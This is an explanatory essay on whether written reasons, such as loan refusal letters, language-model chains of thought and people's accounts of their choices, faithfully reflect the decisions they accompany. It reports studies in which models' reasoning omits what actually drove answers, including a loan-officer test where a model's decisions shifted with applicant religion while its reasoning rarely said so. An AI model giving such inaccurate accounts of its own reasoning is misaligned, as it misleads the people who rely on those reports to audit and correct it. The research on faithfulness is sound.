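# Does a Readable Report Explain the Opaque Decision It Accompanies?

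## How a report can be connected to a decision

People and computer systems often give a reason along with a decision. A bank sends a refused borrower a letter giving reasons, and a chatbot writes out its working before its answer. In both cases the reader gets the decision and some readable text but can't see the process that led to the decision. The text is the *report*, and the process, whatever it may be, is the *decision pathway*. Psychologists studied how the two relate in people long before computer scientists studied the same problem in machines.

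Suppose a lender uses a computer model to screen loan applications. The model takes in an applicant's income, debts, postcode and job history, refuses the loan, and prints "income too low". The applicant's income is in fact low, and that may be why the model refused the loan. But the postcode may have caused the refusal instead, and the model may print "income too low" after almost every refusal because most of the refusal letters it learned from contained those words.

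For American lenders this is also a legal question. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on refusal notices, requires that the reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. It must give the actual reason even if the applicant would find it puzzling, and the commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. But the lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so a reason in this sense explains fairly little.

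Anyone can check a decision made with an old paper scorecard, which gives points for income and for years at one address and sets a pass mark. Current general-purpose AI systems can't be checked this way. They are built on *neural networks*, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as mathematical structures of interconnected nodes, inspired by the brain. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly one node acts on another, until the outputs are right often enough. When an application goes in, each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers and passes it to the next. The list at one layer and one position in the input is called an *activation*. The activations contain information about the applicant's postcode, but usually no single number represents it.

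A *language model* is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, computing what is likely to come next given everything before it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The model typically writes that it needs the third side, uses Pythagoras' theorem to get 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. The working before the answer is called a *chain of thought*, and anyone can read it directly, unlike the activations that produced it.

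### Four possible connections

A printed reason can be connected to a refusal in at least four ways. We can tell them apart by making an *intervention*, which means changing one part of a system, here the report, while holding the rest fixed.

Suppose the lender builds the system in two stages. One stage reads the application and writes a short reason. The other decides from that reason alone. The application can then affect the decision only through the report, so changing "income too low" to "income sufficient" should turn the refusal into an approval. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the same arrangement in a language model a causal chain, from prompt to reasoning to answer.

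Making an answer depend only on the written reasoning is harder than it sounds. A developer can delete the prompt before the model answers, or block the answer from drawing on the prompt directly. *CASE* (2026), a method for making answers depend more on the reasoning, includes a proposition that blocking removes the direct path but leaves in place any prompt information the model has already encoded on the reasoning side. In a two-stage loan system, for example, the first stage might come to write "income too low" for some postcodes and "insufficient income" for others. The second stage could then use the wording to decide by postcode, even though it never receives the postcode itself.

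If the deciding stage also sees the application, there is a *bypass*, a route from input to decision that does not pass through the report. Changing the report then changes some decisions but not others, depending on how heavily the deciding stage relies on it. The decision can also change while the report stays the same. Bao and colleagues point out that language models have this structure by default, because each new word can depend on every earlier one, so the answer can draw on the prompt as well as the reasoning.

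In another design, the network computes an internal state, perhaps a risk estimate, and two parallel branches take it as input. One branch outputs the refusal and the other prints the reason, so editing the printed reason doesn't change the refusal. The reason may still be accurate, since a change in the internal state would change both outputs, but that depends on whether the two branches use the same part of the state.

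Alternatively, a separate program might receive the application and the refusal, then compose a suitable reason. Editing the report doesn't change the decision in this design or in parallel branches, so that test can't distinguish them. Overriding the refusal with an approval and letting everything else run can distinguish them. A branch that reads the internal state still prints "income too low", while a program that works from the outcome now writes a reason for approving. Such a program can get the reason right if it has a log of what the scoring used, but with only the application and the outcome, its reason is a guess.

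"Afterwards" here means after the system has settled on a decision, which may not match the order of the text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied language models choosing whether to call an outside tool. They could read the choice from the activations with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations towards the opposite choice reversed the model's behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new choice instead of resisting it. So a chain of thought can be partly an explanation after the fact, even when it appears before the decision in the text.

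### What to ask of a report

Someone who reads the refusal letter will mostly judge whether the reason makes sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call a report *plausible* if it convinces a reader, and *faithful* if it accurately describes the factors that produced the decision and how they produced it. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading the report, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

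A report can also be useful without being faithful to the decision it accompanies. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random content words in a text when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the nicer-looking explanations more convincing and would make better decisions with them, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge reading a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false explanation for it. They also doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because explanations simplify, so they would rather measure faithfulness by degrees.

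A report can be true and leave things out. If low income and the postcode both counted against the applicant, "income too low" names a real factor but is not *complete*, because a complete report omits nothing that mattered to the decision. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, put this into a formula for language models. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, completeness requires

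I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the prompt still helps to predict the answer for someone who already has the reasoning. If it helps a lot, information from the prompt reached the answer without appearing in the reasoning.

A report can also be correct by luck. A system that prints "income too low" after every refusal is right about everyone it refused for their income. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore require more than a match between a model's self-description and its behaviour. The description must also be *grounded*, meaning that the internal state that drives the decision also causes the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives the corresponding test, which is whether changing the internal property would change the report. The system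 in the example fails this test because it prints the same words after every refusal.

Barez and colleagues argue from a large body of evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful. They break faithfulness into four requirements. *Causal relevance* applies to individual steps. A step is irrelevant if replacing it with its negation leaves the answer unchanged. *Causal dependence* applies to the conclusion, which must come from the stated reasoning. If someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt, a model may copy 32 into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the added line. The text still looks like a sum, but the result came from the prompt. *Completeness* requires the reasoning to disclose every critical causal factor, though not every computation inside the network.

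*Soundness*, the remaining requirement, means that the reasoning follows proper standards such as logic or the law. It differs from the other three because it concerns whether the reasoning is good, not whether the report of it is true. If a lender's model refuses people whose house number is odd and prints exactly that, the report is faithful even though the reasoning is terrible. Barez and colleagues say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they then call the four requirements jointly necessary. Treating soundness as optional seems better, because an auditor looking for bad reasoning needs reports that show it.

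### Why agreement proves little

The letter and the decision fit together: the model refused, and low income is a reason to refuse. How much should that move someone who wonders whether the real cause was the postcode? It depends on how often the same letter would appear under each explanation. Bayes' rule gives the exact form:

odds after reading = odds before × (chance of "income" if income decided ÷ chance of "income" if postcode decided)

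The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose an auditor starts by giving income and postcode a 50% chance each of being the cause. The system prints "income" in 90% of cases when income determined the decision and in 80% when postcode did, perhaps because poor applicants tend to live in poor districts, so the reason nearly always fits. The ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.13. A letter that gives "income" as the reason therefore raises the auditor's probability for income from 50% to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%, which barely helps the auditor tell the two causes apart.

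If the second figure, how often the report names income when income was not the cause, is 10% instead and the first is still 90%, the ratio becomes 9. The same letter then raises the auditor's confidence that income was the cause from 50% to 90%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure in both cases. The second matters just as much, but vendors have less reason to collect it. Anyone who sees only the application and the refusal would often guess income too, and a report no better than that guess adds nothing.

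Researchers can estimate such figures if they know what influenced the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had language models act as loan officers and gave them pairs of applications that differed in one respect. In one pair, the difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion, and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, refused one application and approved the other. Neither piece of reasoning included religion as a factor. The same debt-to-income ratio was described as an insurmountable problem in the refusal and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the approval. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time.

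If the flipped decisions are the ones where religion mattered, the reasoning did not mention religion in 87.6% of them. Even if the reasoning never mentioned religion when it did not matter, an omission would be only 1.14 times (1 ÷ 0.876) as likely when religion did not matter as when it did, so a reader who finds no mention of religion learns almost nothing about whether it mattered.

### Changing things instead of watching them

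Arcuschin and colleagues could get these numbers because they changed the applications, and collecting more ordinary letters would not have provided them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns P(y | x), the chance of y among cases where x happens to hold. Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), the chance of y when somebody forces x to hold. Imagining concerns how a case that has already happened would have gone under different conditions, for instance whether this applicant would have got the loan with a higher income.

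Observing and intervening can give very different answers. *Causal Direction from Convergence Time* (2026) uses the example of intensive care, where patients die more often than others because they are very sick when they arrive. Their higher death rate does not show that sending more patients there would raise deaths. The same problem arises with income and postcode. Because the two are correlated, a thousand refusals with matching letters may fit either cause equally well. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof by Bareinboim and colleagues that, for almost all causal models, observation alone leaves the results of interventions undetermined, however large the sample.

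Bao and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written working. They took GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and replaced numbers in its working with random digits before it gave its answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 1.8% on school-level word problems, but only from 78.2% to 76.4% on additions of long numbers. Then they kept the working fixed and planted a wrong answer in the prompt, in the form "I think the correct answer is" followed by a number. Accuracy on the word problems did not fall, while accuracy on the additions dropped to 22.8%. Although both kinds of working look equally tidy, the model used its working to reach the answer only on the word problems. On the additions, the working had little effect, and the answer came from the prompt by some other path.

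The connection can differ between models on the same task, too. In a follow-up, *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that random working lowered GPT-4's accuracy on addition only from 99.8% to 99.4%, but cut the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, from 99.6% to 27.8%.

An intervention that fills a chain of thought with random digits produces text the model would not normally write. Barez and colleagues warn that an answer may change because the edited text is unusual for the model, rather than because the altered step mattered. They regard telling these two causes apart as an open problem.

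## People explaining their own choices

Researchers have filled language models' reasoning with random digits. They can't do this to people, but they can change what people see before they choose, ask them why they chose as they did, and check whether their reasons include what changed. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many such experiments, added several of their own, and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who give reasons mostly infer what a likely reason would be, much as a stranger would.

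### Stockings and detergent

In one of their studies, an interviewer in a shop showed 52 passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. Each person said which pair was the best quality and explained the choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

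Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, while trying and failing to influence shoppers with the smell of the garments. They guessed that people look along a row from left to right and put off choosing until they have seen the later items. The direction of the effect doesn't seem to be universal, since *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* lists several experiments in which people preferred the middle item, with goods ranging from highlighter pens to chewing gum. We can judge the shoppers' reasons without knowing the cause of the pattern, because the stockings didn't differ, so no difference in knit or sheerness can have decided the choice. A shopper might truthfully say that one pair *looked* finer, but something other than the stockings would have made it look that way.

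In another study, which used word association, 81 male students memorised a list of word pairs and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, such as "ocean-moon" for the detergent brand Tide. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the target answer doubled on average, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none mentioned a pair as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide is the best-known detergent, that their mother uses it, or that they like the box.

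If 10% would have said the target word anyway, then about half of the students who said it after the cue didn't need the cue. For them, "my mother uses Tide" may be true. The others said the word because of the memorised pair, but they gave the same sort of reason. When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected them, but these reports didn't match the real effects. For each target word, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number whom the cue had influenced, and the result ranged from 0 to 244%. So for some words nobody reported the influence, and for others more than twice as many students reported an influence as had been influenced.

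Psychologists call a sincere but false account of one's own reasons a *confabulation*. Nisbett and Wilson's theory is that people asked why they did something judge how plausible it is that a certain kind of cause would produce that kind of response, rather than consulting a memory of the process. They base this judgment on rules and assumptions from their culture, their own observations of what goes with what, or a similarity in meaning between the cause and the response. If someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there, Nisbett and Wilson suspect that this person asked themselves why people in general enjoy parties, then quickly checked that their worst enemies weren't there, which is the only step a stranger couldn't do.

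The theory allows that people can be right about their reasons. Someone hit by a stranger will correctly say that this is why they dislike the stranger, because the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. So a correct reason is weak evidence that the person has looked inward. Nisbett and Wilson illustrate this with an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach one while holding the other. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third said that the swinging cord had given them the idea. Maier also showed some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not. The people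 who correctly named the swinging cord may therefore just have picked the most plausible hint they had seen.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge several weaknesses in their studies. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect. They grant that some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. This could explain the denials in the shop, but it is a weaker explanation for the detergent study, since being influenced by a memorised word pair is not embarrassing. They also concede that people might do better if they were interrupted in the middle of a choice or trained to pay attention to it. Their evidence covers unprepared reports given seconds or minutes after a choice, which is how people usually give reasons.

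### Would an outsider give the same reasons?

If people build their reasons from common beliefs, someone who never took part in the experiment should be able to guess those reasons. Nisbett and Wilson rest much of their case on this *outsider comparison*. They describe an experiment that Nisbett ran with Nancy Bellows, in which women read a long application from a candidate for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the candidate was described as attractive, as having superb academic credentials, as having spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and as having been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers then rated how intelligent, likeable, sympathetic and flexible the candidate seemed, and said how much each detail had affected each rating.

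For example, the real effect of the coffee spill is the average rating from readers whose file included it minus the average from readers whose file didn't. The outsiders saw no file and answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked that person. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together exactly, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means one tends to rise as the other falls.

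| Rating | Readers' reports against outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports against real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were nearly perfect at identifying what had affected their judgements of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses also correlated 0.98 with the real effects. The readers may have known their own minds while the outsiders guessed well, so this result alone settles little. In the other three rows, the readers were wrong in the same way as people who had read nothing. If they had been consulting a memory of their own judgements, they would have had no particular reason to make the same mistakes as outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that researchers speak of awareness only when people describe the causes of their responses more accurately than outsiders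 can.

This standard is a good one, but the experiment applied it to averages. Suppose one reader likes clumsy people, another dislikes them, and both know this about themselves. Their reactions to the coffee cancel out in the average, and so do their accurate reports of those reactions. Much of what people might know privately about their own judgement is how it differs from other people's, and averaging over readers removes those differences. Nisbett and Wilson allow for such personal quirks but suggest they are rare.

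Later attempts to refine the comparison stalled. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) quote the psychologist Peter White, who reviewed a decade of this work and concluded that the original proposal was untestable, partly because people might have access to their own minds and still report badly, or report accurately without it. Johansson and colleagues add that nobody could say what a genuine report should look like, so researchers had nothing to compare a suspect one with.

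### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Some neurological patients confabulate in stark ways. They include split-brain patients, whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. According to NEJM Clinician, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga, who studied such patients, hypothesised that an "interpreter" in the left frontal cortex tries to make sense of things, even for the wrong reasons. Johansson and colleagues point out that what these patients say is often so far from everyday reality that anyone can check that it is false. Healthy people usually give sensible reasons, and a false one looks just like a true one. An experimenter can therefore detect confabulation in a healthy person only when the true answer is known.

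In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to get people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After the person pointed, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the chosen one across the table. For three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter secretly slid over the other photograph. The person picked it up and explained why they had chosen it. For comparison, each person also explained three choices that the experimenter had not switched.

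Two people saw through a badly performed trick and were left out of the analysis, which leaves 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of these, or 13%, at the time. Even counting every swap that anyone claimed in later interviews to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%. Some people had two seconds to choose, others five, and others as long as they liked. Unlimited time helped a little, but even then, with faces that looked quite different, people spotted at most 27% of the swaps on the spot. Overall, it made no difference whether the two faces were similar. Of the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone tried such a trick on them.

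Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap then scored all of them for emotion, detail and certainty, and found no difference between those given after a swap and the rest. The two sets were also about equally long, contained about as much laughter, and were equally often empty. The only clear difference was that people questioned their own motives more after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations. Some explanations must have been confabulated, such as praise for the dark hair of the woman in the photograph when the face originally chosen was blonde. Others fit the original choice instead, as when someone shown a solemn face said they had picked her because she smiled.

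In 2006 Johansson and colleagues repeated the comparison with 80 new people, who noticed 27.5% of the swaps. This time they used word counts and a statistical model of meaning to compare the wording of 228 explanations of real choices with that of 163 explanations of swapped ones, and again found very few differences.

People give a confident, detailed explanation about as easily for a choice they never made as for one they did, so confidence and detail are very weak evidence that an explanation is true. The data don't require the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues also raise, in which confabulation is the norm and truthful reporting is what needs arguing for. Someone holding the photograph they really chose can give the right reasons by describing it, because the features they see may well be the ones that attracted them. But if they are describing the photograph and not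 remembering the choice, their report is right by luck and not *grounded*, since a swap would have changed the report without changing the decision.

### Two objections from 2025

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues suspected that many people had noticed the swap and kept quiet. In 2025 they published two computer versions of the experiment, in which they measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end they revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing every pair.

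In the first experiment, 41 people each made 30 choices between colour photographs, and in 8 of these the chosen photograph was swapped for one they had not chosen. People reported 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of those they hadn't reported. Of the ten people who reported nothing throughout, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. People's pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything.

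The second experiment used black-and-white faces, like the original study, and the result was weaker. The 23 participants mentioned about 60% of the swaps at the time, but later identified only 29% of the ones they hadn't mentioned. Even 29% may be too high, because about a third of the pictures they identified as swapped had not been swapped. Their answers also show signs of hindsight. Before the experimenters revealed the trick, 11 of 20 people mentioned wrong pictures, while afterwards everyone who answered the question said they had noticed them. Still, people's pupils widened after swaps that they neither mentioned nor identified later, so they seem to have registered something.

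Grassi and colleagues have shown that people's silence is not a reliable sign that they missed a swap, at least on a computer with memorable pictures. Their case against the original experiment is weaker. People in that experiment pointed out about 13% of swaps as they happened, far fewer than in either computer version, and interviews revealed relatively few more. Grassi and colleagues say that their results may not fully apply to experiments using card tricks. They suggest that a good trick persuades people that they have misremembered, which would be a sensible response to strong evidence. This is plausible, but a person who accepts the wrong face for a sensible reason still has to invent an explanation for choosing it.

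People can also notice a swap by knowing which picture they chose, without knowing why they chose it. Noticing may not depend only on the picture, either. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected outcomes they had wanted, with very high confidence, when they had reached them through an incorrect action. The explanations also look no better as evidence when people noticed the swap and kept quiet. Eight of the ten silent participants in the first computer experiment said that they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. They knew it was the wrong one, so they were playing along rather than confabulating, but their explanations would have misled a reader just as much.

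The other objection comes from philosophy and concerns the stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have tested the wrong thing, because introspection concerns the process of deciding and they fault people for not knowing the psychological *causes* of that process. It also argues that sceptics confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself and with looking back on a choice already made.

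This objection has some force as a defence of introspection. A shopper who remembers comparing the pairs and thinking that the last one felt smoother may be describing that experience correctly. The experience didn't include the influence of the table layout, so failing to report the layout isn't an error of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledge that they questioned people after the choice. But the practical problem remains, because when the interviewer asked people why they had chosen a pair, their answers left out what had influenced the choice. If introspection doesn't reveal what caused a decision, a stated reason needs other support before it counts as evidence of the cause.

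### When people know how they chose

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from five studies with 1,144 participants in total, published in 2025 by Morris, Carlson and colleagues in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They avoided the problem of averages by working out how each participant had chosen and comparing that with the participant's own report.

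In two of the studies, people chose between imaginary homes to rent. In a third, they chose between real films, knowing they would have to watch the trailer for one of the films they picked. Each person made 100 choices between two options, shown in a table with nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would be asked about it later.

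The textbook way to make such a choice is to add up the attributes, each multiplied by how much it matters:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

V is the value of a home. Each x is the home's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. The person picks the home with the higher V. Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.75 to size and 0.20 to the kitchen, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, while home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. A is worth 0.375 + 0.04 = 0.415 and B is worth 0.225 + 0.18 = 0.405, so the person picks A.

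People often take shortcuts, and Morris and colleagues included three. A person might look only at the most important attribute, which here also leads to A. Or they might count every attribute they care about equally, in which case A gets 0.7, B gets 1.2, and B wins. Or they might note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. Then A gets the full 0.75 for size, B gets 0.20 for the kitchen, and A wins. Together the shortcuts and the full calculation make six possible methods. One choice isn't enough to distinguish them, but over 100 choices they produce different patterns, and a computer can search for the weights and method that best fit a person's choices. Morris and colleagues tested this procedure on simulated choosers whose weights and methods they had set, and it recovered both.

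Only 40% of people used the full calculation, which weighs all nine attributes. Most earlier studies of this kind of choice had assumed everybody did, and Morris and colleagues think this assumption made people look less self-aware than they were. For example, someone who cares only about size and says so will look mistaken to a researcher who assumes they weighed all nine.

After the choices, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute and whether each shortcut described what they had done. For each person, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine weights that best fitted the choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less accurate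 about their overall method, describing it completely correctly 35% and 36% of the time for homes and 47% for films, compared with about 17% by guessing.

The next comparison with outsiders was tougher than the one with the job application. Each new participant, the observer, saw all the choices that one earlier participant had made and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy that the original choosers had not received. The observers' estimates correlated less with the fitted weights than the choosers' reports did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, which puts the observers' correlations at roughly 0.63 and 0.32. The choosers' reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' did for homes, and five times as much for films. Choosers were also right about the method more often, though by a smaller margin.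 Since the observers had seen the same choices and shared the same general beliefs about how people choose, the choosers must have known something more.

The correlation between reported and fitted weights was also higher than most specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists who hadn't heard of the task and asked them to predict the results. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Senior academics gave the lowest predictions, averaging 0.32. For the method, though, the full group's average prediction of 36% was almost exactly right.

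Whatever the choosers knew that the observers didn't may have come from introspection or from ordinary self-knowledge. A person who has always hated small flats could report a high weight on size without having observed anything about these particular choices. Morris and colleagues tested for self-knowledge indirectly. They found that people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and that observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and background. They acknowledge that these results don't rule out self-knowledge. In the terms of the loan example, one internal preference might feed two parallel branches, the choices and the report. Such a report would still be grounded, but if it came from a long-standing belief about oneself, it would miss any change in the preference that the person hadn't noticed.

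Morris and colleagues suggest testing this by shifting people's preference weights in ways they couldn't predict, such as with subtle visual cues, and seeing whether their reports change to match. Researchers have since tried something similar with language models, training particular preference weights into them and then asking the models to report those weights.

### Who gets it right, and do they know it?

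Some of Morris and colleagues' participants described their own choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance, which the averages don't show. Obvious explanations, such as some methods being easier to describe or some people misunderstanding the questions, accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation. Tests of attention and reasoning ability didn't predict who would be accurate, and neither did people's ratings of how reflective and insightful they were about themselves. Some of the variation may be noise, since a correlation over nine attributes is a rough measure of one person's accuracy.

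So people who feel that they know themselves well don't give better reports of how they chose. A general questionnaire doesn't measure confidence in a particular explanation, but that confidence doesn't seem to be a good guide either. People in the photograph experiment sounded equally certain about real and swapped choices. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted something like this. They expect people to feel sure when there are few possible causes and one is prominent and highly plausible, whether or not it had any effect. If they are right, confidence reflects how plausible a reason seems, which a reader can usually judge without asking how confident the person is.

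Psychologists often presume that biases in judgement operate outside awareness, but surprisingly few studies have examined this directly, according to Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues. *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* reports two studies, with 727 people, that tested awareness of 11 classic biases without listing the possible influences for participants. Each task induced one bias. The biases included *anchoring*, where a number that people have just seen shifts their estimate towards it, and the *halo effect*, where a general impression of someone affects judgements of their particular traits.

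Nisbett and Wilson reported small studies of anchoring and the halo effect. In the anchoring study, students learned what one randomly chosen person had done in each of three experiments, then estimated how people behaved on average. This information pulled their estimates strongly in some cases and not at all in others, but the students reported the same moderate reliance on it throughout. In the halo study, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly, and half saw him act coldly and rigidly. Most of those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent attractive, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that these traits had made them dislike him. But the traits were essentially the same in both versions and only his manner towards students differed, so their dislike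 of him had made the traits seem irritating.

The students' explanation was plausible, since an irritating accent could be a reason to dislike someone. Explaining a choice of home was much easier, because the table named every attribute, the experimenters had told people to watch how they chose, and each person repeated the exercise a hundred times. Morris and colleagues accept that these conditions may have made people more aware of what influenced them, and that unlabelled influences may be harder to notice. People seem to report well on attributes they deliberately weigh, but badly on influences they have no reason to suspect. Nisbett and Wilson would also have expected people to report well on their choice of home, because size is a noticeable and plausible reason to prefer one. They also accepted that people know what they are attending to and what they intend. But they were wrong, at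 least for this kind of choice, to expect that an informed outsider would do equally well.

Both bodies of evidence can be true of the same person making the same choice. Morris and colleagues shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two homes on every trial. A habit of favouring whichever home came second would have made a person's choices a little harder to predict, but failing to report it would not have counted as a wrong answer, because position was not one of the nine attributes. The person could report all nine weights accurately and still leave out something that decided many of the choices.

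## Image classifiers that decide through named concepts

People can leave out something that influenced a choice because the choice doesn't have to pass through the reasons they give. An engineer can try to build a machine whose decisions must pass through the reasons it reports. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split an image classifier into two parts. The *concept predictor* takes a photograph of, say, a bird and scores each item on a fixed list of concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", between 0 and 1. The *label predictor* works out the species from those scores alone, without receiving the photograph.

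This design works like the two-stage loan system, with a list of concepts as the report. A person can read the list and, if the model has missed a bird's black wings, correct that score and rerun the label predictor. Koh and colleagues tested this on identifying bird species and grading arthritis in knee X-rays. Their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks, and correcting the concepts made them substantially more accurate. They stress that a correction changes a value inside the model, not the bird itself. That isn't a drawback when judging a report, because the reader wants to know what the model does with the concept.

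To train the concept predictor, researchers need images that people have already labelled with the true concepts. One collection recurs throughout this work, with 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and, in its usual form, 112 yes-or-no concepts. There are then three ways to train the label predictor. In *independent* training it learns from the true concepts and meets the predicted scores only once the model is in use. In *sequential* training the concept predictor comes first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. *Joint* training adjusts both parts at once to make this sum as small as possible:

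λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the label)

λ sets how much weight the concepts get. If λ is zero, nothing ties the scores to the concepts they are named after, and the model is an ordinary opaque network.

### How a score carries more than its name

Suppose a model sorts photographs of two kinds of animal, both of which have tails. The score for "has a tail" is 0.71 for one kind and 0.79 for the other. A person who counts any score above 0.5 as a yes reads "tail present" for both. But the label predictor can put a cut-off at 0.75 and tell the two kinds apart every time. The report is correct and the decision depends only on the tail score, yet "tail present" can't explain the label because it is true of both animals. Researchers call this problem *concept leakage*.

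Joint training rewards such a code. The usual penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. Scoring one kind at 0.71 instead of 0.79 adds about 0.11 to the concept error on each photograph of that kind, or 0.05 averaged over both kinds. Guessing between two equally common labels gives a label error of 0.69 per photograph. With λ at 1, the code can therefore reduce the label error by about thirteen times as much as it increases the concept error.

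Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as a conditional mutual information, like the completeness measure for chains of thought:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where y is the label, c the true concepts, ĉ the scores, and H the uncertainty that remains about the label. Knowing that both animals have tails leaves one bit of uncertainty, the equivalent of a coin toss, and the scores remove all of it, so one bit has leaked. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the same formula but let c stand for the yes-or-no version of the concepts. That comes closer to what goes wrong for a reader, who sees a coarser report than the label predictor does.

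The code also interferes with corrections. If an animal's tail score is 0.71 and a person correctly confirms the tail by setting the score to 1, the score moves above the cut-off and the model replaces a right label with a wrong one.

### Leakage that nobody trained for

Concept scores can carry information beyond the named concepts even under sequential training, in which the concept predictor finishes learning before the labels are used. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the images. Both concepts were then false for every image, so the label predictor should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A concept score depends on how far an image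 lies from the boundary between yes and no, and the remaining digits lie at different distances. The scores therefore carried information about the digits' shapes, although nobody had trained the concept predictor to encode it.

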